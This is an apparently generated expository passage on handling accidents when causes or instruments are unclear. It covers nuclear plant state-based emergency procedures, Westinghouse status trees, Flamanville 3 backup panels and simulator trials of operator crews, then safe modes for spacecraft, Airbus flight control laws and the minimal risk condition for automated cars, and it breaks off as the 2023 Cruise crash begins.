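At first the coolant leaves the core at 297 °C. The pressure is 130 bar, and water at that pressure boils at 331 °C, so the boiling margin is 34 °C. The vessel is full and the steam generators are working. The crew begins a gentle cooldown at 28 °C per hour.

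After 25 minutes the coolant is down to 285 °C, but the pressure has dropped to 85 bar and the margin to 14 °C. The emergency pumps have started automatically. The crew checks the six functions again, finds that the loop's water is now degraded, and switches to the fast cooldown.

Then the breaker fails and one of the injection pumps stops. An hour after the trip, the coolant is at 252 °C, one degree below its boiling point at the pressure of 42 bar. The level in the vessel has fallen below the outlet pipes. The crew switches to restoring the water in the loop. They run every remaining injection pump at full flow and keep cooling through the steam generators, which lowers the pressure and lets the pumps deliver more. Forty minutes later the level is back at the pipes, and they return to the fast cooldown.

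The crew changed strategy three times without asking whether the water was escaping through a seal, a weld or a valve. Two failures occurred at different times, but the crew did not need a procedure written for that combination. If radioactivity, the sign of a burst tube, had appeared in a steam generator, they would have changed strategy again. If the remaining pumps had failed and the core outlet had begun to heat up, they would have moved to last-resort protection.

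Finding the leak might still have let them isolate it, and the state-based procedure gives them time to look.

### The Westinghouse status trees

*Safety Analysis Background for Farley Units 1 & 2* (1985) describes the Westinghouse method at Farley, a nuclear plant in Alabama. The plant had two sets of emergency procedures. The optimal recovery procedures were mainly event-based, while the function restoration procedures set out how to recover a safety function, whatever had disturbed it.

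After a reactor trip, the crew checked that the automatic systems had worked and tried to identify the accident. They then followed the matching recovery procedure and, at the same time, began checking six status trees, one for each critical safety function. If they could not identify an accident, they stayed in the initial procedure and checked the trees from there.

A status tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about plant readings that ends in a colour. Green means that the function is satisfied, and yellow that it is not fully satisfied. Orange means a severe challenge, and red means that the function is in jeopardy. Every ending except green names a restoration procedure. The tree for core cooling shows how this works:

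1. Do at least five of the temperature sensors at the core outlet read above 1,200 °F (649 °C)? If so, the result is red.
2. If not, is the boiling margin above 23 °F (13 °C)? If so, the result is green.
3. If not, do at least five sensors read above 700 °F (371 °C)? If so, the result is orange, and otherwise it is yellow.

Westinghouse required five sensors because a damaged one can give a falsely high reading. A false red would be dangerous because the procedure it leads to includes drastic measures, such as restarting the main pumps when much of the loop is full of steam.

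The margin required in the second question was much larger when an accident had made conditions inside the containment harsh, because instruments are less accurate in those conditions. Unit 1 then needed an indicated margin of 189 °F (105 °C), and Unit 2 needed 223 °F (124 °C). The plant planned modifications to reduce both to about 78 °F (43 °C). Until then, a crew could have an ample real margin but be unable to rely on it.

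The crew checked the functions in a fixed order: core shutdown, core cooling, heat removal through the steam generators, integrity of the reactor's coolant loop, the containment, and the amount of water in the loop. The order follows the barriers that hold back radioactive material, from the fuel outwards. Water in the loop comes last because the core cooling check would already have revealed a dangerous shortage.

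Colour took precedence over this order when more than one function had crossed its limits. If a function was red, the crew stopped the recovery procedure and restored that function immediately. If one was orange, they checked the remaining trees for a red before restoring the highest-ranked orange function. If one was yellow, they could choose whether to switch procedures. For example, if core cooling was orange but heat removal was red, because no steam generator had enough water and feedwater flow was below 377 gallons a minute, the crew dealt with heat removal first, although core cooling ranked higher.

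The leaking pump seal shows how this differs from the French approach. After 25 minutes the boiling margin was 14 °C, so with normal containment conditions the core cooling tree would still be green. After an hour it would be yellow, because the margin had almost gone but the core outlet was far below 371 °C. Neither colour on this tree would require the crew to leave their recovery procedure. That would be fine if they had recognised a loss of coolant, because the recovery procedures contain most of the same actions. If they had chosen the wrong event, this tree would not require them to leave the procedure until the core outlet reached the orange threshold, when the core would already be heating steam above the boiling point.

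Westinghouse's *Design Process of the Farley Status Tree Monitoring System Displays* argues that event-based procedures are the most efficient way to recover from an accident that operators recognise. EDF accepts some loss of efficiency to cover more situations. It says its state-based procedures cover an unlimited number of situations, although how well the response is optimised depends on the complexity of the situation. It tunes the procedures to the most likely accidents.

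EDF's first arrangement, with SPI and U1, was much like the American one. EDF later replaced switching between two sets of procedures with a single graded set, which lets a crew respond earlier to an accident they have misread. The American design gives a better response when the crew has read the accident correctly, and requires less change to existing procedures. These are the designers' reasons for their own methods, and none of these documents measures how much time or safety margin either method gains.

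### Putting the diagnosis on a computer

Farley's crews originally worked through the trees on paper, so somebody had to keep repeating the same questions during an accident. Westinghouse designed a computer system to do this and to display all six colours at once.

Operators who read the gauges themselves could often tell from a needle's behaviour that a gauge was faulty, but a colour on the computer's screen gives no such hint. Westinghouse therefore let operators see how the computer had chosen the colour, showing first the tree and the path taken through it, and then the sensor readings. Operators had to check that a red or orange was correct before leaving a recovery procedure because of it. The check takes time when there is little to spare, but it guards against switching procedures unnecessarily.

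Flamanville 3 uses a computer in a similar way within the French method. According to EDF's *Interface homme* (2023), the computer assesses the plant's state and shows the result in a banner on the operators' screens. From there they can open the full diagnosis, the display for the recommended strategy and the controls for carrying it out. Other displays show the steps the computer took to reach its recommendation. Operators no longer have to work through a guidance document to find the right strategy, as they did on earlier French reactors.

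The crew still does the rest, following the overall strategy on paper, as a logic diagram, and calling up the detailed instructions on screen. The computer does not check whether they follow the strategy or the instructions. A supervisor checks that the strategy suits the state of the plant. An on-call safety engineer checks this independently, using separate instructions, and can ask for a change. The shift manager takes over this monitoring until the engineer arrives.

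All of them have time to do this because the EPR's designers automated the urgent actions. The plant should need no action from the control room for 30 minutes after the first significant signal. A crew that had to act within two minutes would have little choice but to accept the computer's recommendation.

The state-based approach is also hard to replace once a design relies on it. Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, noted that the EPR safety case assumed state-based procedures in its claims about what operators could do. A future plant owner who wanted a different approach would have to justify the change.

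### Losing the computerised interface

An operator who relies on a computer to assess the plant needs some way to carry on without it. Flamanville 3 has several layers of backup. The control room has four full workstations, and any of their process screens can show any display, so if one fails, the crew can move to another. The crew can also use the supervisor's workstation in place of an operator's.

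If the workstations become unavailable, the crew moves to a conventional backup panel in the same room, with buttons, lamps, alarm windows and chart recorders. A separate signalling panel shows when the workstations or the control system's main computer platform has failed, or when the automatic protection system can no longer do its job, so the crew does not have to judge from a frozen screen whether the computer has stopped working.

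Their next steps depend on the state of the plant and how long the computer is out. If the plant is running normally and the outage is short, they hold the power steady from the panel. If the outage lasts longer, they shut the reactor down and keep it in a safe state. If an accident is under way, they continue the emergency procedures from the panel. It has the controls and readings needed to reach a safe state in every accident within the design basis, and in some beyond it. EDF also provides for using the panel when the plant's standard control system has failed.

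The crew has much less help at the panel. Its procedures and alarm instructions are on paper, and the recorders provide the only history. The main screens suppress alarms that are irrelevant to the state of the plant, but the panel does not. EDF lists automatic diagnosis as a function of the computerised interface, so a crew at the panel would presumably have to work through the six state functions by hand. They can do this because the state-based method began on paper, but they would probably be slower, and they would be reading the state of the plant from an unfamiliar layout.

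The backup interface meets a higher safety standard than the computerised interface it replaces. EDF Energy's *Pre-Construction Safety Report* for the British version of the EPR puts the backup in Class 1, the highest safety class, and the computerised interface in Class 3. Engineers can build a simple panel to a high standard more easily than a large computer system with hundreds of displays. For the American version, the *U.S. EPR Final Safety Analysis Report* requires that operators be able to use the backup to manage an accident even if a shared software fault has disabled the automatic protection system.

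The crew at Flamanville can also use the panel before anything fails, as a second source of information, particularly when judging how safe the plant is. If the panel and the screen show different readings, the computer may be faulty. Comparing them will not reveal a faulty sensor if the same sensor supplies both.

Whether the panel should stay switched on for this purpose has been discussed in Britain. The UK EPR GDA Project's *Resolution Plan for GI-UKEPR-CI-06* (2011) records that the project had submitted its reasons why it was not practicable to keep this backup interface working during normal operation. If the panel stays off, crews cannot get used to it in their daily work. They would have to learn to use it on a simulator and keep practising there, because unused skills fade, as Bainbridge warned.

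Fire or smoke could also force the crew out of the control room. Flamanville 3 has a remote station for this, with two operator workstations and a smaller one for supervision. From there, the crew can bring the reactor to a safe shutdown, even if the plant has lost its outside power supply. But EDF did not design the station for an accident at the same time as the evacuation. The station also uses the same kind of computerised interface as the main control room, so a software fault common to both could leave the evacuated crew without working screens and unable to reach the backup panel in the main control room.

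## What simulator trials show when causes are hidden or instruments are wrong

Since Three Mile Island, researchers have put licensed crews into full-scale simulators and given them accidents that their procedures did not fully cover, sometimes with false readings. The crews in the three sets of trials described here used Westinghouse-type procedures, so the results apply more directly to the American method than to the French one. No trial had a comparison group using the older, purely event-based procedures, so the results cannot show how much the newer procedures helped.

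### Gaps the crews had to fill

Roth, Mumaw and Lewis (1994), in *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies*, asked how much crews still have to work out for themselves when they have detailed step-by-step instructions. They simulated two types of accident for crews from each of two plants during regular retraining, with up to 11 crews per plant and 38 cases in all. They filmed the crews and distinguished actions directed by a procedure step from those the crew took on its own initiative.

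Every scenario required crews to go beyond the written steps. They had to find a leak when the step did not explain how, and reach a relevant procedure that their current one did not lead to. They had to tell whether pressure was falling because of their own cooling or a new fault, and decide whether to start a safety system that would help one function but might delay another. Sometimes they had to leave a sequence of steps that was not helping, or skip steps that did not suit the situation.

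In the first scenario, 11 crews at one plant faced a leak from the reactor's loop into the shutdown cooling system, which runs partly outside the containment. A relief valve sent some of the water to a tank inside the containment, which burst and set off radiation alarms there. Then a pipe broke in a neighbouring building and set off more alarms. The alarms inside the containment led crews into the procedure for an ordinary loss of coolant. That procedure included a step requiring them to identify and isolate the leak, but no link to the separate procedure for this kind of leak.

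A high-pressure alarm from the shutdown cooling system had sounded seconds before the reactor tripped, among many other alarms, and six of the 11 crews were unaware of it. The five crews that knew of it checked the system's readings, and four of them identified the problem early. Of the other six, four learned of the leak only when an instructor, playing a worker in the neighbouring building, phoned to report it or hint strongly at it. One found the leak by asking what could be filling the tank and then going through a printout of past alarms. The last never located it. In a real accident, early detection might have let a crew isolate the leak before the pipe broke, after which it would have been too late.

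Eight crews ended with a single explanation that covered the alarms in both buildings. Two believed they had two separate leaks, and one had only a vague idea that something was wrong with the shutdown cooling system. Five crews had started with an implausible explanation. Three of these later found a better one, and each time it came from someone other than the person who had proposed the first. This modestly supports having a safety engineer or technical adviser check the plant separately.

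Ten of the crews thought of closing a valve that might have stopped the leak. Six closed it straight away and four held back, three of them because they had no written instruction to do it. Those who gave reasons for going ahead had checked that they could reopen the valve, that the system's pumps were already off, or that their superiors agreed.

Crews also had to interpret steps that looked simple. One step required them to check whether the pressure in the steam generators was stable or increasing, because falling pressure can mean a broken steam line. When six crews reached this step, the pressure was falling only because they were cooling the plant. A literal "no" would have sent them back to the first step, and perhaps made them repeat the same loop. Five of the six treated the pressure as stable and moved on, as their training intended. One of these five crews discussed the decision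 aloud, listing the cold water going into the reactor and the steam generators and noting that they had no other sign of a broken line.

The second accident was a total loss of water to the steam generators, together with a leaking pressurizer relief valve, which most crews found without help from the procedures. In one version, a caution allowed crews to start emergency injection if conditions "degraded". Injection would have made up for the leak but might have delayed the recovery of the steam generators. Most crews did not realise they had this choice and let conditions get worse until they reached an explicit limit. In the other version, the crews restored the water, then returned to a procedure with steps that would have cut it off again. Most crews noticed this and skipped those steps.

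In each scenario, at least one crew, or about 10 percent, had difficulty finding the source of the problem and acting on it. With so few crews (at most 11 per scenario), the true rate could be several times higher.

### A burst tube without radiation readings

The largest set of results comes from a 2006 experiment with 14 licensed crews in the Halden Reactor Project's simulator in Norway. Its purpose was to test human reliability analysis (HRA), the methods safety analysts use to estimate how likely people are to fail at a task (Forester, Dang and colleagues, 2014, *The International HRA Empirical Study*). Analysts predicted how the crews would perform, and the researchers compared the predictions with what happened.

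Every crew faced a burst steam generator tube and a total loss of feedwater, each in a basic and a harder version. Because of simulator problems, only ten crews were analysed for the loss of feedwater, which left 48 runs in total.

In the simpler version of the burst-tube scenario, 1 of 14 crews failed to identify and isolate the damaged steam generator in time. In the harder version, a steam line broke at the same moment, the reactor tripped at once, and the radiation readings from the steam circuit failed without warning. In that version, 7 of 14 crews failed to isolate the generator in time. The steam line break also made the situation more confusing, so the lost readings may not account for the whole difference.

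*International HRA Empirical Study* (Bye, Lois and colleagues, 2011) explains how crews missed the fault. The step for finding a burst tube relied on radiation indications, and there were none. The water level in one steam generator was rising relative to the other two, which should have suggested that water was entering from the reactor's loop. Crews who noticed this carried on with the procedure because they had satisfied the step as written. A later step on controlling the levels offered another chance, but only 2 of the 14 crews switched to the right procedure around that point, and they relied on their own knowledge to do so.

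Several Halden crews then attributed a falling loop pressure to their own cooling and wrongly moved to the procedure for stopping emergency injection. Cooling accounted for only part of the fall, and the rest was due to a leak. Roth's crews had made the same kind of judgement about steam generator pressure, but in their case cooling did explain the reading. To tell the two situations apart, a crew has to know roughly how much the pressure should fall from cooling alone, which neither procedure step specified.

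A French crew might have had similar trouble, because without the radiation readings, operators at Flamanville would lose half of their evidence for switching to the burst-tube strategy.

### A leaking valve shown as closed

The harder burst-tube run added a second fault late in the recovery, when many crews lower the loop's pressure by briefly opening a relief valve on the pressurizer. The valve did not close completely. Half the crews had an indicator that showed it open, and half had one that showed it closed, as at Three Mile Island. The researchers counted a crew as successful if, within five minutes, it gave the order to close the block valve, a second valve in the same line.

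All seven crews whose indicator showed the valve open succeeded. Five gave the order within 30 seconds, and the slowest took just under three minutes. All seven crews whose indicator falsely showed it closed missed the limit. The fastest of these, whose loop pressure happened to be falling, gave the order after 5 minutes and 53 seconds. Three others took 18, 23 and 33 minutes, and three never gave it. If the indicator had made no difference and seven of the 14 crews were going to fail anyway, the chance that those seven would all have the false indicator is 1 in 3,432.

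The five-minute limit was harsh in this case. The emergency pumps were replacing most of the water the valve let out, so for most crews the loop pressure held steady or rose slightly. The alarm on the tank that collects this water appears whenever crews use the valve, and it had already cleared. Bye and colleagues concluded that these crews had no obvious reason to investigate the valve in those five minutes.

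Two of the three crews that never closed the block valve recognised fairly early that the loop was leaking, and turned to the procedure for a burst tube with a further loss of coolant. Another crew, which eventually closed the valve, turned to the same procedure when it saw the boiling margin running out. These crews could choose a suitable procedure without first tracing the leak to the valve, because they could see what was happening to the loop.

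The remaining crew never understood the problem. It was supposed to switch procedures if it lost the boiling margin or if the pressurizer level fell below 10 percent. The margin was gone, but the level was still above 10 percent. An operator suggested switching, but the supervisor decided against it, probably after misreading the "or". The crew had the right state-based rule and a correct reading of the lost margin, but once again gave too much weight to a reassuring pressurizer level.

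### False water levels and false flow

A crew without feedwater can still cool the core by "bleed and feed", the same injection and venting used in the French strategy for restoring heat removal. At Halden, crews were to start it when the level in two of the three steam generators fell below 12 percent, or when pressure in the loop rose because the loop was losing too little heat.

*Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance* (Liao, Forester and colleagues, 2016) reports that with all the gauges working, all ten crews started bleed and feed before the steam generators boiled dry. In the harder version, two of the three gauges stuck slightly above 12 percent while the real level fell to zero, so a crew waiting for the level condition would never have seen it met. A weak pump also seemed to offer another source of water but could not deliver it in time. Seven of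 the ten crews started after the steam generators were dry, failing the first criterion. The second criterion allowed another 25 minutes, and all seven met it, most with time to spare.

The failure rate in the same ten runs is therefore 70 percent by the first criterion and zero by the second. Extra time and further warning signs helped the crews that failed the first criterion recover, although many of the analysts had expected such crews to be more likely than usual to fail the second. A false reading that delays a crew is much less dangerous when the accident leaves time for other evidence to build up.

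Four crews at an American plant faced a different false reading. Three of the four backup feedwater pumps failed. The fourth started and showed full flow, but a valve left in the wrong position diverted the water before it reached the steam generators. The control room had no indicator for that valve. The status tree for heat removal did not turn red, because the computer treated the flow reading as evidence that water was arriving. The crews had to notice that the steam generator levels were still falling, conclude that the flow reading was false, and start bleed and feed within 45 minutes of shutting the reactor down, and all four did so.

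Four successes are weak evidence, because crews that failed half the time would still succeed four times in a row about once in 16 tries. But the result fits the others, because the crews had true level readings that contradicted the false flow reading. They could not see the misplaced valve from the control room and did not need to find it before acting.

The same crews did worse a few minutes later. Once they got water flowing again, a tube burst in the first steam generator they fed. The feedwater could hide the extra water coming in through the tube, and little steam was flowing past the radiation detectors. Three of the four crews failed to isolate the steam generator and control its pressure before a relief valve would be expected to open. In a separate scenario with a burst tube and no complications, none of three crews failed.

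| What the crews faced | Main evidence still available | Crews that missed the criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Burst tube, readings working | Radiation and a rising water level | 1 of 14 |
| Burst tube and broken steam line, radiation readings lost | A rising water level | 7 of 14 |
| Leaking valve shown as open | The valve indicator | 0 of 7 |
| Leaking valve shown as closed | A nearly steady loop pressure, and readings from the relief tank | 7 of 7 |
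| No feedwater, level gauges working | All three levels | 0 of 10 |
| No feedwater, two of three level gauges stuck | One working level gauge and other signs of lost cooling | 7 of 10 at first, then 0 of 7 |
| False feedwater flow | Falling water levels | 0 of 4 |
| Burst tube hidden by feedwater | Few early signs | 3 of 4 |

These results suggest that state-based procedures work better when crews do not know the cause of a problem than when they do not know the state of the plant. Crews who could see that the steam generators were losing water could act without knowing why. But crews stayed on a procedure path suited to a different state when they could not tell whether a steam generator was taking in water from the loop, or whether the loop was still leaking. This is an inference from different scenarios, since no one ran the same accident once with only the cause hidden and once with only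 the state hidden.

Designers can use this distinction to check, for each reading that triggers or blocks an action, what the crew would see if it were wrong, and how soon. The status tree did not reveal that the flow reading was false, but working level gauges elsewhere in the control room could. The crew had no sign that the closed-valve indicator was wrong for at least five minutes.

A crew can also lose track of the plant's state when every instrument that matters is working. In another American scenario, an electrical panel failed and set off a flood of alarms just before the main coolant pumps lost the cooling for their seals. The crews had to stop the pumps within a minute of recognising the loss and start a backup pump before the seals passed 110 °C. All four crews failed the task. More instruments would probably not have helped, because the alarms had already given the crews more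 than they could handle.

### Following the procedure to the letter

About 15 minutes after the relief valve began to leak, one Halden crew concluded that the plant was losing coolant. The supervisor decided about 15 minutes later to move to the right procedure, but first wanted to meet its entry condition exactly. The crew therefore let the boiling margin fall outside its limit, although they foresaw this. Liao and colleagues suggest that some operators cope with stressful situations by following the procedure text literally, because it reduces how much they have to think.

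Literal compliance can also cause trouble when a step conflicts with normal practice. One step in the Halden trials instructed crews to cool the loop by releasing steam at the maximum rate. Operators normally release steam cautiously, because doing it too fast can trigger automatic protection. In the plain burst-tube runs, four crews triggered automatic isolation of the steam lines. Three of them lost time recovering, and one missed the time limit for cooling.

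Crews also overlooked parts of the procedures. The Westinghouse-type documents have a reference page of conditions that apply throughout a procedure, and notes and cautions between the steps. Some crews did not read the reference page before starting, or read it but failed to act when one of its conditions was later met. A note about checking the relief tank for a leaking valve came several steps before the crews used the valve, and few remembered it when they needed it. A printed reminder is a weak safeguard when an action depends on a condition that may arise at any time, so a person or a computer has to keep checking for that condition.

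Roth and colleagues describe three views of what procedures are for. The first is that they should give detailed guidance for every contingency. This view has some merit, because some gaps are easy to close once found. For example, by the time the study was published, the generic guidelines already included the missing link from the loss-of-coolant procedure to the procedure for leaks outside the containment. But writers who close gaps one at a time face the same growth in combinations that made event-based procedures unworkable.

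On the second view, procedures need not be optimal, as the IAEA accepted in 1985. This justifies a step that wastes some time or water, but not one that would cut off the water supply a crew has just restored.

On the third view, operators deal with unanticipated situations by working out what is happening and planning a response. Roth and colleagues found much evidence for this, but they had chosen scenarios in which the procedures would be inadequate, so their results do not show how often that happens in real accidents.

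Yves Dien, who studied the use of procedures at EDF, criticised designers in the 1990s for making two incompatible demands of operators: to follow the procedure strictly, and to show initiative wherever it turns out to be inadequate. Operators can be faulted for breaking the rules if they depart from a good procedure, or for failing to use judgement if they follow a bad one, and people may decide only afterwards whether the procedure was good.

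The trials support Dien's argument. Some crews got into trouble by waiting for a written limit when they could have acted earlier. Others used their judgement to explain away a falling pressure and stopped looking for a leak. Telling all crews to think more, or to comply more strictly, would have helped some of them and hurt others.

Stating the purpose of each important step would be more useful. The crew that talked through the steam generator pressure knew the step was meant to find a broken steam line, so it could look for other signs of one. At Halden, the step after closing the relief valve was to check whether the loop pressure was increasing, in order to catch a valve that still leaked. A steady pressure should therefore have counted as a warning. Procedure writers could also specify in advance which departures from the procedure a crew may make on its own authority and which need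 a second person's agreement. Operators would then have less reason to guess how an investigator might later judge them.

### What counted as a failure

These counts are not reliable estimates of how often crews would fail in real accidents. At Halden, some time limits were based on what trainers expected of a good crew. One such limit gave crews 25 minutes from the rupture to isolate a damaged steam generator, well before any core damage would occur. In the later American study, the NRC tied every limit to core damage or to a physical event such as a relief valve opening, partly to avoid this problem. Even so, a crew could miss an estimated time and still keep the plant stable.

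The researchers also deliberately made the scenarios hard by combining failures that would rarely occur together and hiding the readings on which the procedures depended most. The NRC's final report on the Halden trials adds that the crews kept control of the reactor throughout and redirected the procedures when these were not achieving their goals. But operators in a simulator know that nobody will be hurt, and instructors played all the workers outside the control room, so real accidents may be more stressful and the response harder to coordinate.

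The trials are better at exposing bad assumptions. In *Conclusions on Human Reliability Analysis (HRA) Methods*, Forester, Dang and colleagues warn analysts against assuming that a crew has correctly diagnosed the problem once it enters symptom-based procedures. A team from Mexico's national university made this assumption, as its method allowed. It estimated a 3.7 percent chance that a crew would fail to isolate the steam generator without radiation readings, but half the crews failed. It estimated a 2.5 percent chance of failure for the leaking valve shown as closed, and every crew failed. Even allowing for the small samples and strict limits, those estimates were far too low. A safety case that credits operators with following a state-based procedure therefore has to include the chance that they misread the state.

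### Computer diagnosis

Before their main study, Roth and others compared crews of training instructors with an early artificial intelligence program, the Cognitive Environment Simulation, in two versions of the leak into the shutdown cooling system. The program used the same evidence and followed the same line of reasoning as the crews, but it detected disturbances sooner and traced their consequences more thoroughly. The crews spent much of their time carrying out procedures and diagnosed mainly when that work eased.

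The researchers built the program to model how operators think, and did not test whether it would help crews do better. Still, the comparison shows that a computer could be useful for keeping track of an alarm that six of 11 crews missed, and for continuing to look for an explanation while the operators worked through their steps. Programs are now far more capable, but they still need the right evidence. During the first five minutes of the Halden valve leak, a program that relied on the valve indicator and the loop pressure could have reached the same wrong conclusion as the crews. To avoid this, it would have had to check the relief tank as well and allow for the indicator being wrong.

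Any trial of a diagnosis aid should therefore include runs with false sensor readings and runs in which the aid gives a wrong diagnosis. Researchers could then measure how often the crew rejects a wrong diagnosis, how long this takes, and whether the crew maintains the safety functions in the meantime. If they tested the aid only with working instruments, they would learn only how much it helps in cases that crews already handle fairly well.

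## Choosing a safe state and the degraded modes that lead to it

The crews in the simulator trials knew what they were aiming for: a reactor that was shut down, cool and full of water. Designers of other machines first have to decide what the equivalent is. A safe state should pass three tests:

- The system can reach it from any condition it is likely to be in when something fails.
- The system can hold it until people have found the cause or taken over.
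- The system can do both without the component that failed.

Stopping passes all three tests for a factory robot arm bolted to the floor, unless the arm has pinned someone. Springs clamp its brakes when the power goes off, so the arm stops even if the power supply fails, and it can stay stopped for weeks.

An aircraft fails the first test because it cannot stop in the air. Its nearest equivalent to a safe state is steady, level flight, which lasts only as long as the fuel. A crew with two hours of fuel must land within that time, whether or not they have found the cause.

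A shut-down reactor without cooling fails the second test because it still produces heat, at roughly 1 percent of full power after an hour and half a percent after a day. For a reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat at full power, half a percent is 15 megawatts, enough to boil away about 24 tonnes of water an hour. A reactor's safe state therefore has to include working cooling, and the third test applies to the pumps and their electricity supply.

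A two-legged robot needs its motors to stay upright, so cutting the power makes it fall, perhaps onto someone. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of safety methods for robots controlled by learned models, argues that no response is safe for every robot. Stopping immediately can also be dangerous when a robot is carrying a person or holding something hot or fragile. Depending on what still works, the robot may first need to steady itself, back away slowly or put down its load.

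A state that fails the second test can still serve as a step towards another state. If a pumping station's batteries last eight hours and the repair crew needs twelve to get there, running on batteries is a degraded mode, and the designers still have to decide what the station does when the batteries run out.

### Spacecraft safe mode

A radio signal takes about four and a half hours to reach a spacecraft near Pluto, and the reply takes as long again. A craft in trouble cannot wait nine hours for instructions while its battery drains, so engineers give it a safe mode. The craft enters this simple configuration by itself when a check fails, for example because the battery voltage is too low, the craft is pointing the wrong way or the main computer has stopped responding. The details differ between missions, but a typical craft does the following:

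1. It cancels its stored commands, which assumed that everything was working.
2. It switches off its instruments and other non-essential equipment, but keeps the heaters that stop its fuel lines and batteries from freezing.
3. It turns its solar panels towards the Sun, often using simple light sensors instead of the more precise star cameras.
4. It connects its radio to an antenna with a wide beam, so that Earth can hear it even if it is pointing only roughly the right way. The cost is a very low data rate.
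5. It waits for the ground team.

Switching off equipment gives the craft more time to find the Sun. Suppose its battery holds 600 watt-hours and its equipment normally uses 400 watts. In darkness the battery would last an hour and a half, or four hours if safe mode cuts the load to 150 watts. Once the panels produce more than 150 watts, the craft can stay in safe mode for weeks.

The same steps work for a stuck valve, a software fault or a damaged sensor, so the craft can carry them out without identifying the cause. It sends its recorded data to the ground team, which diagnoses the problem.

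Safe mode does not suit every stage of a mission. NASA's New Horizons went into safe mode on 4 July 2015, ten days before it was due to fly past Pluto, after its main computer became overloaded. The team recovered it within days. For the flyby itself, the team had set the craft to correct faults and continue observing, because it would have missed its chance to observe Pluto while waiting for instructions. Engineers make a similar choice for the engine burn that puts a craft into orbit, since stopping the burn halfway may cause the craft to fly past the planet.

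In June 1998, the solar observatory SOHO had a safe mode that failed the third test. A faulty command sequence had left one of its gyroscopes switched off. SOHO's emergency mode, which points the craft at the Sun, relied on that gyroscope to sense how fast the craft was rolling, but nobody had checked that it was running. When SOHO entered the mode, its thrusters responded to a meaningless reading and made it spin faster. The ground team saw that two gyroscopes disagreed, trusted the one that was off and switched off the one that was working. SOHO tumbled, its panels turned away from the Sun and the team lost contact. Engineers needed about three months to get it pointing at the Sun again.

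### Airbus flight control laws

Since an airliner has to keep flying, Airbus designed its flight controls to degrade in steps. In its fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's sidestick sends signals to computers, which move the control surfaces on the wings and tail. The rule the computers use to turn stick movements into surface movements is called a control law. The A320 and A330 families have three main ones, which differ slightly between models:

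| Law | What the stick does | Protections | Typical reason for entering it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Forward and back sets how hard the aircraft curves up or down. Sideways sets how fast it rolls. | Limits on load (the g-force), pitch, bank, speed and angle of attack | The computers have enough valid data |
| Alternate | Forward and back works as before. Sideways often moves the surfaces directly. | The load limit remains. The others disappear or become weaker ones that the pilot can override. | Two of the three air data units have failed |
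| Direct | Each stick position gives a fixed surface position, and the pilot trims the aircraft by hand. | None, though stall and overspeed warnings can still sound | Further failures or, on an A320 in alternate law, lowering the landing gear |

The angle of attack is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If it gets too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. In normal law, the computers prevent this by lowering the nose, even if the pilot is holding the stick fully back. But if the sensors were wrong, this protection could push an aircraft that was flying safely towards the ground. The computers therefore turn this protection off when they can no longer rely on the data it needs. They can keep the load limit because it uses accelerometers, which do not depend on the airflow.

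In November 2014, the protection stayed on with bad data in a Lufthansa A321. Two of the aircraft's three angle-of-attack sensors froze in the same position as it climbed out of Bilbao. The two frozen sensors agreed, so the computers rejected the third, which was correct. The false readings indicated that the aircraft was close to a stall, and the computers lowered the nose. The aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the crew stopped the descent, and they had to keep pulling on the stick to hold their height. The pilots eventually switched off part of the air data system, which forced the aircraft into alternate law and removed the protection. This degraded mode made the aircraft easier to fly, but the computers could not switch to it automatically because the bad data had passed their checks.

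Removing a protection also has a drawback, because the pilots lose a safeguard just when they have lost some of their instruments, as happened before Air France 447 stalled over the Atlantic in 2009. The cockpit display therefore shows a message with the name of the new control law and a warning that protections are lost, and amber crosses replace the green marks for the pitch and bank limits. On the A320, the instructions that accompany the message also set a lower maximum speed. In direct law, the display also shows a message to trim by hand.

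If the computers fail completely, the pilots of an A320 can still use the rudder pedals and a mechanical trim wheel. Airbus meant these controls only for holding the aircraft steady while the pilots restart the computers. Each degraded mode needs fewer sensors and computers than the mode above it, so it can keep working after more kinds of failure, but it leaves the pilots with more work.

### The minimal risk condition

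A car can stop almost anywhere, but some places are much safer than others. SAE International's *J3016* (2021), which defines the levels of driving automation, calls a car's safe state the minimal risk condition. It is a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue.

At Level 3, the automation drives, but a person must be ready to take over and is responsible for reaching the minimal risk condition when it is needed. A Level 3 car may sometimes reach it alone, for example when there is a clear shoulder. At Levels 4 and 5, the automation must be able to reach it without help. If a failure disables the automation altogether, a separate vehicle function may still bring the car to a controlled stop in its path.

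Under this definition, the car may stop in its current path, leave the traffic lanes or return to its depot, depending on the failure and the surroundings. BSI's *Minimal risk condition*, an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, gives two examples. A car with a minor sensor fault on a highway might pull onto the hard shoulder, while a slow shuttle in a town with a damaged forward laser sensor might halt at once. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024) classifies the manoeuvres that lead to a minimal risk condition and sets test procedures for the two simplest, a straight stop and a stop within the lane.

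Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar writing for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022), objects that this flexibility makes the definition circular. If the minimal risk condition is whatever the automation can achieve in its present state, the automation always achieves it. A system that can only stop in its own lane would then count as Level 4.

Smith would separate the state a car can attain from the state people should expect of it. If a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, no automation could reach the shoulder, so stopping in the lane is the best anyone could expect. But suppose a car hits a deer and loses the sensors it needs to check the way to the shoulder, while the rest of the car works and the shoulder is clear. Stopping in the lane may still be the best the car can do, but the automation has failed because people should expect it to reach the shoulder. This applies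 the third test to driving. Smith admits that engineers would have to decide which parts belong to the automation, which is hard when a brake actuator serves both the automation and an ordinary driver.

Regulators have left much of this open. In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The drafting papers use the more modest term "mitigated risk condition". Under proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the vehicle should end up fully stopped with its parking brake on, but it may stop in the lane, on the shoulder, off the highway or in the nearest parking spot. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), SAE pointed out in April 2026 that the reporting rules would not require companies to report a vehicle that reached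 this condition in an unsafe place, and that the text did not define an unsafe place.

### The Cruise crash

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was crossing a junction in San Francisco beside a Nissan with a human driver. A woman had walked into the crosswalk ahead against the signal and stopped in the Nissan's lane. The Nissan hit her and threw her in front of the taxi.

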